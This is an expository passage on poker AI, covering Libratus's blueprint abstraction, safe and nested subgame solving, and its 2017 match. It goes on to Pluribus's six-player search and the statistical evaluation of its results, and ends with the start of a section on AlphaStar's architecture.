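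Similar hands can also be grouped. A king-high flush and a queen-high flush play much alike, so a program can put them in the same group, or bucket, and use one strategy for both. Libratus did not group hands on the first two betting rounds. On the third, an algorithm sorted 55 million card combinations into 2.5 million buckets, an average of 22 in each. On the fourth, it sorted 2.4 billion combinations into 1.25 million buckets, an average of nearly 2,000 in each. Together, the two kinds of grouping shrank the game to about 10¹² decision points. Brown and Sandholm call the solution to this smaller game the blueprint.

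They computed the blueprint with Monte Carlo CFR and a shortcut. In the second half of the run, the program usually skipped actions that had done very badly so far. If an action's total regret R was below a negative threshold C, the program explored it with probability

K / (K + C − R),

where K is a positive constant. The probability is 1 at the threshold, falls to 1/2 when R is K below it, and never goes under 2%, so the program can still notice if a bad action starts to pay. Skipping made the computation three times faster. It also helped with a side effect of the buckets. Hands in one bucket may have different best strategies, and each pulls the shared strategy its own way. With the shortcut, situations that never come up in real play stop pulling.

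Neither the shortcut nor this kind of card grouping has been proven to produce a strategy that approaches an equilibrium, even of the small game. Libratus plays the blueprint directly only in the first two rounds, where the blueprint is detailed. In the last two, it uses the blueprint to estimate how much each hand is worth.

Before playing from the blueprint, Libratus removes some rarely used actions. CFR leaves a little probability on actions that an exact equilibrium would never use. Earlier programs set these small probabilities to zero, which can reveal information about the program's hand. Suppose a program opens by just calling 6% of the time with bad hands and 4% of the time with good ones. If it removes every probability under 5%, a call always means a bad hand. Libratus removes an action only if it would take that action less than 4% of the time with every possible hand.

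### Why a program cannot solve part of a hand on its own

A chess program can analyze a position without using the moves that led to it. This approach fails in poker, and *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows why with a game called Coin Toss.

A coin lands heads or tails with equal chance, and only its holder sees the result. She can sell the coin or play it. Selling earns her 50 cents if it landed heads and costs her 50 cents if it landed tails. If she plays, a second player guesses the side. She loses $1 if he is right and gains $1 if he is wrong. He can also forfeit and pay her $1, which he should never do.

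If he guesses heads with probability q, playing earns her 1 − 2q dollars with heads and 2q − 1 with tails. His best choice is q = 1/4. Playing then earns her 50 cents with heads and costs her 50 cents with tails, the same as selling, and she averages zero. If the selling prices are swapped, so that tails earns her 50 cents and heads costs her 50, his best choice becomes q = 3/4, even though the guessing part of the game is unchanged. He therefore cannot work out how to guess without knowing what she could have earned by selling.

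In poker, a subgame is everything that can follow a given sequence of bets and shared cards, across all the private cards the players might hold. How to play it depends on what the opponent could have earned in other subgames she chose not to enter.

Programs before Libratus dealt with this by assuming that the opponent had followed the blueprint so far, working out a range for her hand from that assumption, and solving the subgame against that range. Suppose the Coin Toss blueprint has the holder play 3/4 of her heads and half of her tails. By Bayes' rule, a coin in play shows heads with probability 0.6, so the guesser always guesses heads. A holder who notices this can sell every heads and play every tails, for an average of 75 cents. She could have won only 50 cents on average against the guesser's silly blueprint strategy, which was to guess heads half the time, guess tails a quarter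 of the time and forfeit a quarter of the time. Researchers call the method unsafe subgame solving because the recomputed strategy can be worse than the one it replaced, as it is here.

### Giving the opponent a choice

Safe subgame solving makes no assumption about how the opponent reached the subgame. The program adds a first step in which the opponent chooses, for each hand she might hold, whether to enter the subgame or take a fixed payment. In the oldest version, the payment is what she could have earned in the subgame against the blueprint. The program then solves this augmented subgame and plays its own strategy from the solution.

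In Coin Toss, the guesser's opponent can take a payment of 0 with heads or 50 cents with tails instead of entering. If the guesser always chose heads, she would take the payment with heads and enter with tails, collecting $1. To give her no reason to enter, he must limit her expected winnings from entering to 0 with heads and 50 cents with tails. If he never forfeits, he can do this by choosing heads with a probability q between 1/2 and 3/4. Any such q leaves her no better off than before, whichever way the coin landed and however she has been playing.

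Many strategies meet this condition, including the old blueprint with its pointless forfeits. One rule for choosing among them, Maxmargin, makes the smallest margin as large as possible, where a hand's margin is the amount by which entering falls short of the payment. Maxmargin gives q = 5/8 and cuts the holder's best average to 37.5 cents.

The ideal q of 1/4 is still not permitted, because it would let her earn 50 cents by playing heads, where the blueprint allowed her 0. But she could already get 50 cents for heads by selling, so playing heads against the blueprint would have meant giving up that amount. The guesser can safely let her have it back. Brown and Sandholm call this amount a gift. Adding it to the payment for heads widens the permitted range of q to between 1/4 and 3/4, and the Maxmargin rule now picks q = 1/2.

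The payments can also be improved. Against the best possible guesser, the holder wins an average of 50 cents with heads and loses an average of 50 cents with tails. If the payments are set to those amounts, the only solution is q = 1/4. The guesser can therefore find the right strategy knowing only what it would be worth to the holder with each side of the coin.

| How the guesser chooses | Chance of guessing heads | Holder's best average |
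|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% (tails 25%, forfeit 25%) | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 100% | $0.75 |
| Safe, Maxmargin | 62.5% | $0.375 |
| Safe, Maxmargin with gifts | 50% | $0.25 |
| Safe, with exact equilibrium values | 25% | $0 |

### How good the estimates have to be

Nobody knows the exact values in no-limit hold'em, so Libratus uses the blueprint's estimates. Brown and Sandholm's Theorem 1 bounds the damage from errors in them. Let σ* be the least exploitable strategy that the program could reach by changing its play only inside the subgames. Suppose the estimate for every opposing hand is within Δ of what that hand would really earn against σ*. If the program solves each subgame it meets by maximizing the smallest margin, the resulting strategy σ′ satisfies

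exploitability(σ′) ≤ exploitability(σ*) + 2Δ.

The proof starts from the fact that σ* is one of the available strategies. Playing σ* would hold every opposing hand to at most Δ above its estimated value, so the strategy that maximizes the smallest margin must do at least as well. The estimate may also be up to Δ above the true value, so the total is at most 2Δ. The proof makes no assumptions about how the opponent plays.

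The theorem has two limitations. The new strategy σ* keeps the blueprint in the first two rounds, including any mistakes, and nobody has measured Δ for the full game. When the payments are estimates, σ* can be more exploitable than the blueprint, though only within the theorem's bound. An experiment in a two-round version of hold'em suggests that the estimates can be good even when the strategy behind them is not. Brown and Sandholm solved an abstraction 0.02% of the size of that game. A perfect opponent could beat the resulting strategies by 112 mbb/game in one seat and 21 in the other, yet the estimated value of the better seat was 35 mbb/game, close to the true value of 37. This estimate is an average over all hands, whereas the theorem needs a good estimate for each hand.

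The seven and two of different suits make the worst starting hand in two-player poker, and a sensible opponent folds them at once. Older safe methods still guarded against that hand in every later subgame. Libratus raises the payment for each hand by the gift, the amount the opponent would have given up by getting this far with it, so it concentrates on hands she is more likely to have. This is an inference about her cards, but it uses the computed cost of each action and would be the same for any opponent who made the same bets.

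When a hand first reaches the third betting round, Libratus solves the subgame once with the unsafe method, then uses the safe method for every opposing bet after that. It does not start the round with the safe method because storing the necessary values would have made the blueprint about 50 times larger. In medium-sized tests, the unsafe method had done well against other programs and usually had low exploitability.

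### Bets outside the abstraction

An opponent can always bet an amount that the abstraction leaves out. Earlier programs rounded such bets to a nearby size. If a program has computed responses only to bets of $100 and $200, rounding works for a $101 bet but less well for $150. An opponent who finds an amount the program handles poorly can bet it repeatedly.

From the third round on, Libratus adds the opponent's actual bet to the game and solves a new subgame that begins just after it. The payment for each hand she might hold is now the most she could have earned with an action already in the abstraction. The program looks for a reply that makes her bet no more profitable than those actions, whatever she holds. If she bets again, it repeats the process, using the latest solution in place of the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving. DeepStack, which the Alberta group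 built independently at about the same time, uses a similar technique.

Libratus treats every hand in these subgames separately, without buckets. Each game in the match ran on 50 nodes of a supercomputer in Pittsburgh, and Libratus took an average of 13 seconds per hand, less than any of its opponents. When it first solved a subgame, the program also raised or lowered all its bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8%, so its opponents kept facing sizes they had not prepared for.

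### Overnight repairs

In the first two betting rounds, Libratus usually still rounds the opponent's bet to a size in its abstraction. The blueprint already distinguishes every hand in these rounds, and solving a subgame so early would require heavy simplification. The abstraction includes many bet sizes for these rounds, but some rounding error remains, which the third module, the self-improver, reduces.

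Each evening during the match, the self-improver went through the day's bets on the first round. Take two neighbouring sizes in the abstraction, A and B, measured as fractions of the pot. Every bet x between them added the smaller of x − A and B − x to that gap's score. With sizes of 0.5 and 1, for example, a bet of 0.7 of the pot added 0.2. A gap scored high if the professionals often bet there and their bets lay far from the sizes already covered. For the two gaps with the highest scores, the program solved the game that follows a new size of

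(A + B + 2AB) / (A + B + 2),

which is about 0.71 of the pot in the example. If the computation had settled well enough by morning, the solution became part of the blueprint.

In this computation, the opponent could also choose a standard bet size that the blueprint already covered. The program's reply to the new size therefore had to work even if she divided her hands between the two sizes in the way that was best for her. Without the standard size as an alternative, the program would have computed its reply as if she made the new bet with every hand she wanted to bet.

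Brown and Sandholm write that "to a first approximation" Libratus did not exploit its opponents. It used the professionals' bets to choose where to add detail, then calculated an equilibrium to choose how to play there. In *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, Sandholm contrasts this with the usual aim of learning in games, which is to model an opponent and exploit her. A strategy learned that way suits one opponent, but he calls Libratus's repairs "universal". That seems fair for these two nightly additions, since a new opponent with different habits would face the same sound reply to a bet of 0.71 of the pot.

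The qualification "to a first approximation" is needed because Libratus also used a riskier variant. Each night it also took the professionals' most common bet size of the day and solved the game following that bet, without including a standard size as an alternative. This calculation treats every bet the opponent makes in that situation as being that size. The resulting reply can win more than a balanced one against a player who does bet that way, but a player who mixes bet sizes may be able to exploit it. Libratus therefore used it only against a player who had chosen exactly that size the last eight times he bet in that situation.

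This is a very simple case of opponent modelling in the narrow sense, because one player's record determines how the program plays against him. Sandholm and Brown (2017) said in a public question session, published in *Science AMA Series*, that the program "doesn't look at statistics of its opponent", which is slightly too strong. The program did ignore the cards its opponents had held, even those they showed, and by agreement it did not use how long they took to act.

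The riskier variant made little difference because the professionals changed their bet sizes almost every day. The balanced additions mattered far more, and by the end of the match Libratus was using strategies from them in roughly half of all hands.

### Tests in smaller games and against another program

Before the match, Brown and Sandholm tested the methods in poker games with two or three betting rounds. These games are small enough for a computer to find the worst-case opponent and measure exploitability exactly. In the first experiment, both players used the same two bet sizes, so unfamiliar bets could not affect the results. The table gives exploitability in mbb/game.

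| Test game | Blueprint only | With unsafe solving | With safe solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, small | 91.3 | 5.51 | 22.6 |
| Two rounds, large | 41.3 | 397 | 9.84 |
| Three rounds | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

Safe solving cut exploitability by a factor of at least four in every game. The unsafe method cut it further in the small game, but in the large game it made play almost ten times more exploitable than the blueprint it was supposed to improve.

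In Brown and Sandholm's large game, unsafe solving failed with the finest blueprint, which had 30,000 buckets, but helped with coarser ones. It lowered exploitability from 284 to 66 with 200 buckets and from 165 to 38 with 2,000. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, found a milder form of the same pattern in three small games, where unsafe solving did well with poor blueprints and less well as the blueprints improved.

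Safe solving also has a weakness. If the opponent always takes the payment, play inside the augmented subgame doesn't affect its result, so a solution may contain bad moves there, like the forfeits in Coin Toss. In the real game, the opponent may well reach that subgame. Kubíček and colleagues therefore make the opponent enter it with a tiny probability for every hand, in proportion to the blueprint's range, which forces the program to play sensibly inside. The strategy remains safe, and in some cases it was less than half as exploitable as an ordinary solution. They have not yet tried this method in Texas hold'em.

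The second experiment tested replies to unfamiliar bets. One player could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot, while the other had prepared only for 0.5 and 1. Rounding the 0.75 bet to a prepared size with the best available formula left the second player exploitable for 1,465 mbb/game, about twice what a player loses by folding every hand in heads-up hold'em. Nested safe solving reduced this to 119 mbb/game, and the unsafe version reduced it to 148. Most of the improvement therefore came from computing a reply to the actual bet, with a smaller contribution from safety.

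Brown and Sandholm then played Libratus in the full game against Baby Tartanian8, their earlier program, which had won the 2016 computer poker competition. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/game) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint with low-probability actions removed on the last two rounds | 18 ± 21 |
| Nested solving, using only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | 59 ± 28 |
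| Nested solving, as in the match | 63 ± 28 |

The blueprint alone was no better than Baby Tartanian8, the old champion, so Libratus's advantage came from solving subgames during play. The third version won by nearly as much while using only bet sizes its opponent knew, so Libratus did not win simply by making unfamiliar bets, which Baby Tartanian8 rounds to sizes it knows. For comparison, Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs in the competition by 12 ± 10 and 24 ± 20.

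### The January 2017 match

Four specialists in the two-player game, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou, played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days at a Pittsburgh casino. They shared $200,000. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and each player's share of the remaining $120,000 depended on how much better he did than the worst of the four.

To reduce luck, the organizers put the players in pairs, and whatever cards one member of a pair received against Libratus, Libratus received against the other. When both players had bet everything before the last card, the organizers averaged the result over all the cards that could still come. Many of the other conditions favoured the professionals, so that a win for the program would be hard to dispute. The professionals chose the schedule, thought for as long as they liked, and could use software and outside helpers in the evenings.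 They also saw each day's hands afterwards, including the cards Libratus had folded. Each hand started with stacks of 200 big blinds, which makes the game larger and harder than the other common choice of 100.

Libratus won by 147 mbb/game. In *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI*, Spice (2017) reported for the university that this came to more than $1.8 million in chips at the stakes used, and that the program finished ahead of each of its four opponents. The humans never led and came closest on the sixth day, according to TribLive (2017), a local newspaper.

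The published p-value is 0.0002, meaning that a result like this would be very unlikely if the sides were equally good. The calculation treats the hands as independent, although both the program and the professionals changed their play during the match. The p-value is therefore a rough guide to how much luck could matter over 120,000 hands, but the margin is large enough that the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. The match did not measure exploitability, which is how much the program would lose to a worst-case opponent. The full game is too large for anyone to compute such an opponent's strategy, and four people may not find every weakness in 20 days.

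Sandholm and Brown attributed much of the program's advantage to its bet sizes. People typically bet between half the pot and the whole pot, and can keep only one or two sizes balanced. Libratus bet from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot, and could balance about ten sizes at once. Each size needs a different proportion of bluffs. In the betting game of the previous section, a player should bluff with 1 in 11 worthless hands when betting a tenth of the pot, and with 20 in 21 when betting 20 times the pot.

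## Pluribus: six-player poker with a fixed strategy

In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy keeps a program from losing on average against any opponent, but it offers no such guarantee with six players. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus from mostly the same components as Libratus, and it beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em, the most widely played form of poker.

### What goes wrong with more than two players

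Six-player poker has an equilibrium, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it. Brown and Sandholm explain that the same is true even of two-player games that aren't zero-sum. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because any two-player game can be made into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a dummy player who absorbs the gains and losses. The best complete method can handle only a handful of strategies per player.

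Finding an equilibrium might not help much anyway. *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes a game in which three players each put a stand at one of twelve spots around an island, arranged like the hours on a clock. If all three spots are different, each player earns the sum of the distances to the nearest stand in each direction, so the three incomes total 24. Stands at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock are an equilibrium, because each earns 8 and no player can gain by moving alone. The same is true of stands at 1, 5 and 9, and at 2, 6 and 10.

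Suppose Alice computes the first of these equilibria and sets up at 12, Bob computes the second and sets up at 1, and Candy computes the third and sets up at 2. Each plays a strategy from some equilibrium, yet Bob earns 2 while Alice and Candy earn 11 each. Players can't mismatch like this in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

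Two players can also gain at the third's expense. If Alice and Bob set up on opposite sides of the island, Candy earns 6 wherever she goes, and Alice and Bob share the other 18. Nine teams entered programs in each of the 2009 and 2010 competitions. Two of the three programs in a game sat opposite each other in 67.6% of rounds in the first competition and 96.7% in the second, compared with about 23% for random play. A program's ranking depended on how often it found such a partnership and how much it earned from it.

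*A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) describes a family of equilibria in a tiny three-player poker game. In these equilibria, one player can shift winnings from a second player to a third while still playing an equilibrium strategy, so the second player can lose winnings without having made a mistake.

Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up equilibrium as the goal and tried to build a program that consistently beat people, including elite professionals, without guaranteeing that it would. With six players, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) still ensures that the program does about as well in training as the best single strategy would have done against the same opponents. But those opponents are copies of the program, and professionals would play differently.

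### The blueprint and Linear CFR

Like Libratus, Pluribus starts from a blueprint, a strategy for a simplified version of the whole game. Six copies of the program started by playing one another at random and learned by Monte Carlo CFR, without data from human games. The simplified game allowed between 1 and 14 raise sizes, depending on the situation. In each betting round after the first, it grouped the possible card combinations into only 200 buckets. In the second round, each bucket held an average of 6,434 combinations, whereas Libratus had kept every combination separate.

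The main change to the learning algorithm dealt with the early iterations of CFR. The strategies in these iterations are close to random, but their regrets stay in the running totals. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, illustrate the problem with a player who has three actions, worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. In the first iteration she picks at random and averages about −333,333, so the actions worth 0 and 1 each get a regret of about 333,333. After that, the regret for the action worth 1 gains only one point per iteration on the regret for the action worth 0, so ordinary CFR needs 471,407 iterations before it plays the better action every time.

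Linear CFR multiplies the regrets from iteration t by t. After T iterations, the first one has a weight of 2/(T² + T) instead of 1/T, and the player in the example settles on the better action after 970 iterations. The weights from 1 to 970 add up to about 471,000, so these iterations make about the same total correction as 471,000 unweighted ones. Pluribus used this weighting for the first 400 minutes of training, until the extra arithmetic took more time than it saved. Brown and Sandholm suspect that it made learning about three times faster.

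The blueprint took eight days to compute on a single 64-core server. This used 12,400 core hours, which would have cost about $144 to rent at the time. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) reports that Libratus's precomputed strategy took millions of core hours.

### Why ordinary look-ahead fails

Pluribus normally plays from the blueprint only in the first betting round. From the second round on, it searches, computing a finer strategy for the situation it has reached. Libratus always searched to the end of the hand, but every additional player makes that calculation many times larger, so Pluribus often has to stop partway and estimate what the rest of the hand is worth.

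Chess programs routinely look some moves ahead, score the positions they reach and choose the move that leads to the best score. The same method fails in Rock-Paper-Scissors, even when looking only one move ahead. Suppose the first player scores each option before writing one down, assuming that the second player will follow the equilibrium and choose each gesture a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors all score 0, so the even mixture scores no better than playing rock every time. But if the first player always plays rock, a second player who notices can switch to paper and win every round.

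Better scores wouldn't solve the problem. Brown, Sandholm and Amos change the game so that any round with scissors is worth two points, which makes the equilibrium 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. Every option still scores exactly 0 against that mixture, so a program can't work out the mixture from the scores. The scores are correct for an opponent who never changes strategy, but a real opponent can change.

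### Four ways to finish the hand

Brown and colleagues solved this by giving the opponent one more decision where the look-ahead stops. She chooses among several continuation strategies, each a complete plan for the rest of the game, and must make the same choice in all positions she can't tell apart. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the plans could be always rock, always paper and always scissors. A first player who always chose rock would lose to an opponent who chose paper, so the search arrives at playing each move a third of the time.

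They proved that this recovers an equilibrium strategy in two-player zero-sum games if the list includes every possible plan and the program has the value of each plan against an equilibrium player. Poker has far too many plans to list, but even a short list allows many combinations because the opponent chooses a plan separately in each situation she can distinguish. Ten plans and 100 such situations give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

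Brown and colleagues tested the idea in Modicum, a two-player program that ran on a four-core processor. The table shows its results in mbb/game, with 95% confidence intervals, against Baby Tartanian8 (the 2016 computer champion) and Slumbot (the 2018 champion).

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Look-ahead with one plan | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
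| Look-ahead with several plans | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Searching with one plan helped a great deal. The extra plans turned narrow losses into narrow wins, but they probably helped more by making the program harder to exploit. In a shortened form of hold'em where exploitability can be measured, answering an unfamiliar bet by searching with one plan worked less well than rounding the bet to a familiar size. Searching with 16 plans worked almost as well as preparing for that bet in advance.

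Pluribus uses four plans for each player. One is the blueprint. Each of the other three multiplies the blueprint's probability of one action (folding, calling or raising) by five, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30% in some situation, the version biased towards folding folds 56% of the time, calls 28% and raises 17%. Every player still in the hand chooses a plan, including Pluribus. In Modicum only the opponent could choose, which gave her an advantage and made Modicum too cautious.

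Brown and Sandholm call this kind of search the most important improvement behind six-player play and estimate that it cut the computing and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000. When three or more players reach the second betting round, the search stops at the start of the third round or just after the second raise, whichever comes first. In later rounds, or with two players left, it runs to the end of the hand.

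### A strategy for every possible hand

Before Pluribus acts, it computes a balanced strategy for every hand it could be holding, weighting each hand by the probability that it would have reached this point with that hand under its own strategy. Pluribus can't work out how often to bluff from its actual cards alone because, as in the betting game, the right number of bluffs depends on how many winning hands it would also bet.

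If an opponent bets an amount that the search left out, Pluribus adds the bet and searches again from the start of the betting round. It keeps its own earlier actions in that round fixed for the hand it actually has, but lets the other players' strategies change. Pluribus uses unsafe search, which assumes that opponents have followed Pluribus's strategy so far. Searching from the start of the round limits that assumption to earlier rounds.

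Pluribus acts on the strategy from the last iteration of its search. The theory of CFR favours the average across iterations, but Brown and Sandholm avoided it because it still contains traces of bad actions. They accepted that this could make the program more exploitable in principle, but judged its play too unpredictable for anyone to take advantage.

A search takes 1 to 33 seconds on two ordinary processors. Playing against itself, Pluribus averages 20 seconds per hand, about twice as fast as professionals play.

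### Whether the four plans are a model of the other players

Brown and Sandholm call Pluribus's strategy "fixed", meaning that it doesn't adapt to its opponents' tendencies. The program does compute new strategies throughout a hand, but these calculations depend only on the cards and bets of that hand. Pluribus starts each hand from the blueprint again, regardless of earlier hands, and has no information about who is sitting in which seat.

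Pluribus's search considers that other players may change strategy, which seems to conflict with playing without an explicit model of them. The four plans it considers for each player resemble types that poker players recognise, such as the timid player who folds too much and the aggressive one who keeps raising, so one could argue that they are a small theory of how people play.

Pluribus's search calculates which of the four plans, or which mixture of them, would win an opponent the most, and looks for a strategy that performs well against that choice. It never estimates which plan the opponent is following, so it guards against a tendency to fold too much only where folding more would benefit the opponent. The biased plans aren't meant to represent weak players. In a two-player equilibrium, all the actions a player mixes between are equally good, so she loses nothing by shifting probability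 from one to another as long as her opponent doesn't react. Pluribus also chooses among the same kinds of plan for its own future play, so the list describes the ways a hand might continue more than it describes opponents.

Pluribus does have a model of other players under Albrecht and Stone's broad definition. It predicts their hands from their bets and assumes they will pick the most profitable of four plans. It uses the same model for everyone, with no estimate of how a particular person plays. The only goal it assigns to players is winning chips, which comes from the rules of the game.

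### The matches against professionals

In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. Each had won more than $1 million at poker, and the pool included the four specialists who had lost to Libratus. The professionals kept the same aliases throughout so they could study one another's habits, and Brown and Sandholm did not disguise which player was Pluribus. Decisions had no time limit. Players earned between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand, depending on their results, from a total of $50,000.

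Pluribus lost chips, with a raw result of −70 mbb/game and a standard error of 88, according to Kim and Sandholm's *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026). The published result of +48 mbb/game comes from AIVAT, a method that removes some of the effect of luck.

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, designed it for the common situation in which experimenters know how one of the players makes decisions. It needs a rough estimate of what each situation is worth, and makes three kinds of adjustment:

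- **Cards.** If Pluribus receives a pair of aces, AIVAT subtracts the estimated advantage of aces over an average hand. If it receives a bad hand, AIVAT adds something back.
- **The program's own random choices.** Suppose Pluribus bets half the time and checks half the time with some hand, and the estimates are 3 big blinds for betting and 1 for checking, an average of 2. When it happens to bet, AIVAT subtracts 1 from the final result, and when it happens to check, AIVAT adds 1.
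- **Hands it might have held.** The opponents couldn't see Pluribus's cards, so they would have acted the same way if it had held others and made the same bets. AIVAT averages the outcome over all those hands, weighted by how likely Pluribus was to play each of them this way.

The adjustments for cards and random choices average out to zero because they use the true probabilities. A poor estimate of what a situation is worth therefore removes less luck, but it can't favour either side in the long run. In two-player no-limit hold'em, Burch and colleagues cut the standard deviation by 68%, which allows the same conclusion from about a tenth as many hands. For Pluribus, the adjustments cut the standard error from 88 to 25, which would otherwise have required about 12 times as many hands.

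The raw loss is consistent with the adjusted win. If Pluribus's true rate was +48, a raw result of −70 is 1.3 standard errors below it, a gap that ordinary bad luck can explain.

In the second experiment, one professional at a time played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands at home. Each was paid $2,000, and whoever did better received another $2,000. The copies couldn't team up, because they didn't adapt to their opponents or know who they were. To further reduce the effect of luck, Brown and Sandholm replayed every hand with another copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and compared the two results. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player in the world at this form of poker, played the same format after they had submitted the final version of their paper. Facebook AI (2019), which collaborated on Pluribus, published his result.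 The figures are in mbb/game.

| Test | Hands | Pluribus's win rate | Standard error | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one Pluribus | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| One professional, five copies (Elias and Ferguson together) | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |
| Elias alone | 5,000 | 40 | 22 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson alone | 5,000 | 25 | 20 | 0.107 |
| Loeliger alone | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | not given |

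### How much 10,000 hands can show

A win rate of 48 mbb/game is very high for six-player poker, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 97. The p-value of 0.028 is one-tailed, meaning it counts only the chance of a result at least this favourable to Pluribus if the program had no real advantage. A two-tailed test would give about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The professionals also played 13 hands more than planned, and including them would have raised the win rate from 47.7 to 50.9, so the average was still sensitive to a few hands even after AIVAT reduced the variance.

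Poker researchers were used to uncertain results, even from long matches. Burch and colleagues mention an earlier match in which professionals beat a program called Claudico by more than 90 mbb/game over 80,000 hands, but the result was only borderline statistically significant.

The test with one professional and five copies of Pluribus gives a more precise estimate, but it was easier for Pluribus in one respect, because four of each copy's five opponents were also copies, as in training. The test with five professionals at the table is a better test of whether a strategy learned in self-play works against unfamiliar opponents, but its evidence is weaker. Together, the two experiments make it likely that Pluribus was better than most of these professionals, though by how much is unclear. Loeliger's result is too close to zero to show that Pluribus was better than him.

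Seven years later, Kim and Sandholm pointed out that AIVAT is unbiased only if experimenters choose its estimates before they see the results. By tuning the estimates to the published Pluribus hands, they could "show" that every player had won, and also that every player had lost, each time with overwhelming statistical significance. They know of no real use of AIVAT that broke this rule, and write that the Pluribus results were correct. But outsiders can't recalculate the +48, because the published hands don't include the probabilities behind Pluribus's actions. Adjusting for the cards alone, Kim and Sandholm got averages between −98 and −22, with standard errors of 75 or more, too large to tell whether Pluribus was winning or losing.

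The matches are weaker evidence of whether people could learn to exploit Pluribus. By 2019 people had learned to beat the StarCraft and Dota programs after some practice, so Brown and Sandholm looked at how Pluribus did from day to day. Its results held fairly steady over the 12 days, which they took as a sign that the professionals had found no weakness. However, the professionals had much less opportunity to look for one than the players in the Libratus match, who played 120,000 hands and spent evenings on shared analysis. The most active of the 13 professionals facing Pluribus played 9,121 hands, and the least active 488.

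### Where Pluribus departs from human habit

Pluribus learned without human examples, so its play can serve as an independent check on conventional poker strategy. Its play supports the advice to avoid limping, which means entering a hand by just calling the big blind, except for the player in the small blind, who has already put in half the big blind. Pluribus limped early in training and gradually stopped.

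Pluribus makes donk bets far more often than professionals do. In a donk bet, a player who ended the previous round by calling opens the next round with a bet. Players traditionally regard this as a mistake (a "donkey" is a bad player). Michael Gagliano, one of its opponents, also noticed that it used bet sizes that people don't use. Elias thought its main strength was mixing its actions in a truly random and consistent way, which people try to do but mostly can't.

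Pluribus shows that a player can donk bet often and still beat professionals. This doesn't prove that donk betting is right, because Pluribus's strategy isn't guaranteed to be optimal.

### Why self-play may have been enough

MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, offer an explanation for why Pluribus did well without a guarantee. Some multiplayer games are close to a bundle of separate two-player contests, one for each pair of players, in which whatever one side wins the other loses. Let δ be the largest error from treating a player's payoff as the sum of her results in these contests. Let γ be the most anyone could gain in a single contest by changing strategy. MacQueen and Wright proved that when a player trained by self-play meets new opponents in a game with n players, she earns at most

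(n − 1)γ + 2δ

less than she did in training. If both numbers are small, much of the two-player protection survives.

Texas hold'em is too large to check, so the researchers used a three-player version of the miniature game Leduc hold'em. They ran CFR+ 900 times to get 30 sets of 30 strategies, and estimated δ and γ separately for play within each set. Across the 30 sets, δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004, which puts the limit on losses at about 0.026 per hand. The actual losses when strategies from different runs met were smaller than that. In a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which partners rely on shared conventions, δ and γ were much higher, and strategies from different runs played badly together.

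MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good players of six-player hold'em also stay in a part of the game that nearly splits into pairs. This is plausible because good players fold most hands early, so usually only a few are left to compete for a large pot. The rules also ban collusion, so players may not form partnerships like those that decided the Lemonade Stand competitions. But the Leduc test covered only opponents that had also learned by self-play, and nobody has measured δ or γ for the game that Pluribus played against people.

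## AlphaStar: StarCraft II from human replays and a league of opponents

A two-player game of StarCraft II is zero-sum, so an equilibrium strategy would not lose on average, just as in heads-up poker. Poker programs approach such a strategy with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which tries every action at a decision. That is impractical in StarCraft, where a player chooses from about 10²⁶ actions thousands of times per game. DeepMind instead trained a neural network to imitate people, then had it play for 44 days against a growing pool of other networks, some of which were trained only to find its weaknesses.

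### One decision

At each step, AlphaStar receives a list of up to 512 units and buildings, a coarse map of 128 by 128 squares, and general facts such as its resources and the time elapsed, rather than a picture of the game. Vinyals and colleagues withheld whatever the game would hide from a person, so enemy units in the fog of war don't appear in the list. For enemy units that are visible but outside the camera's view, the list gives little more than owner and position.

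One part of the network processes the list by comparing each unit with the others, and another part processes the map. The results go into a recurrent memory, a set of numbers that the network updates at every step and carries through the game. If a scout sees six enemy aircraft and then dies, the aircraft disappear from the list, and only the memory can still hold that information when AlphaStar chooses what to build a minute later. Training, rather than a programmer, determined what the memory stores, according to what helped the network choose good actions.

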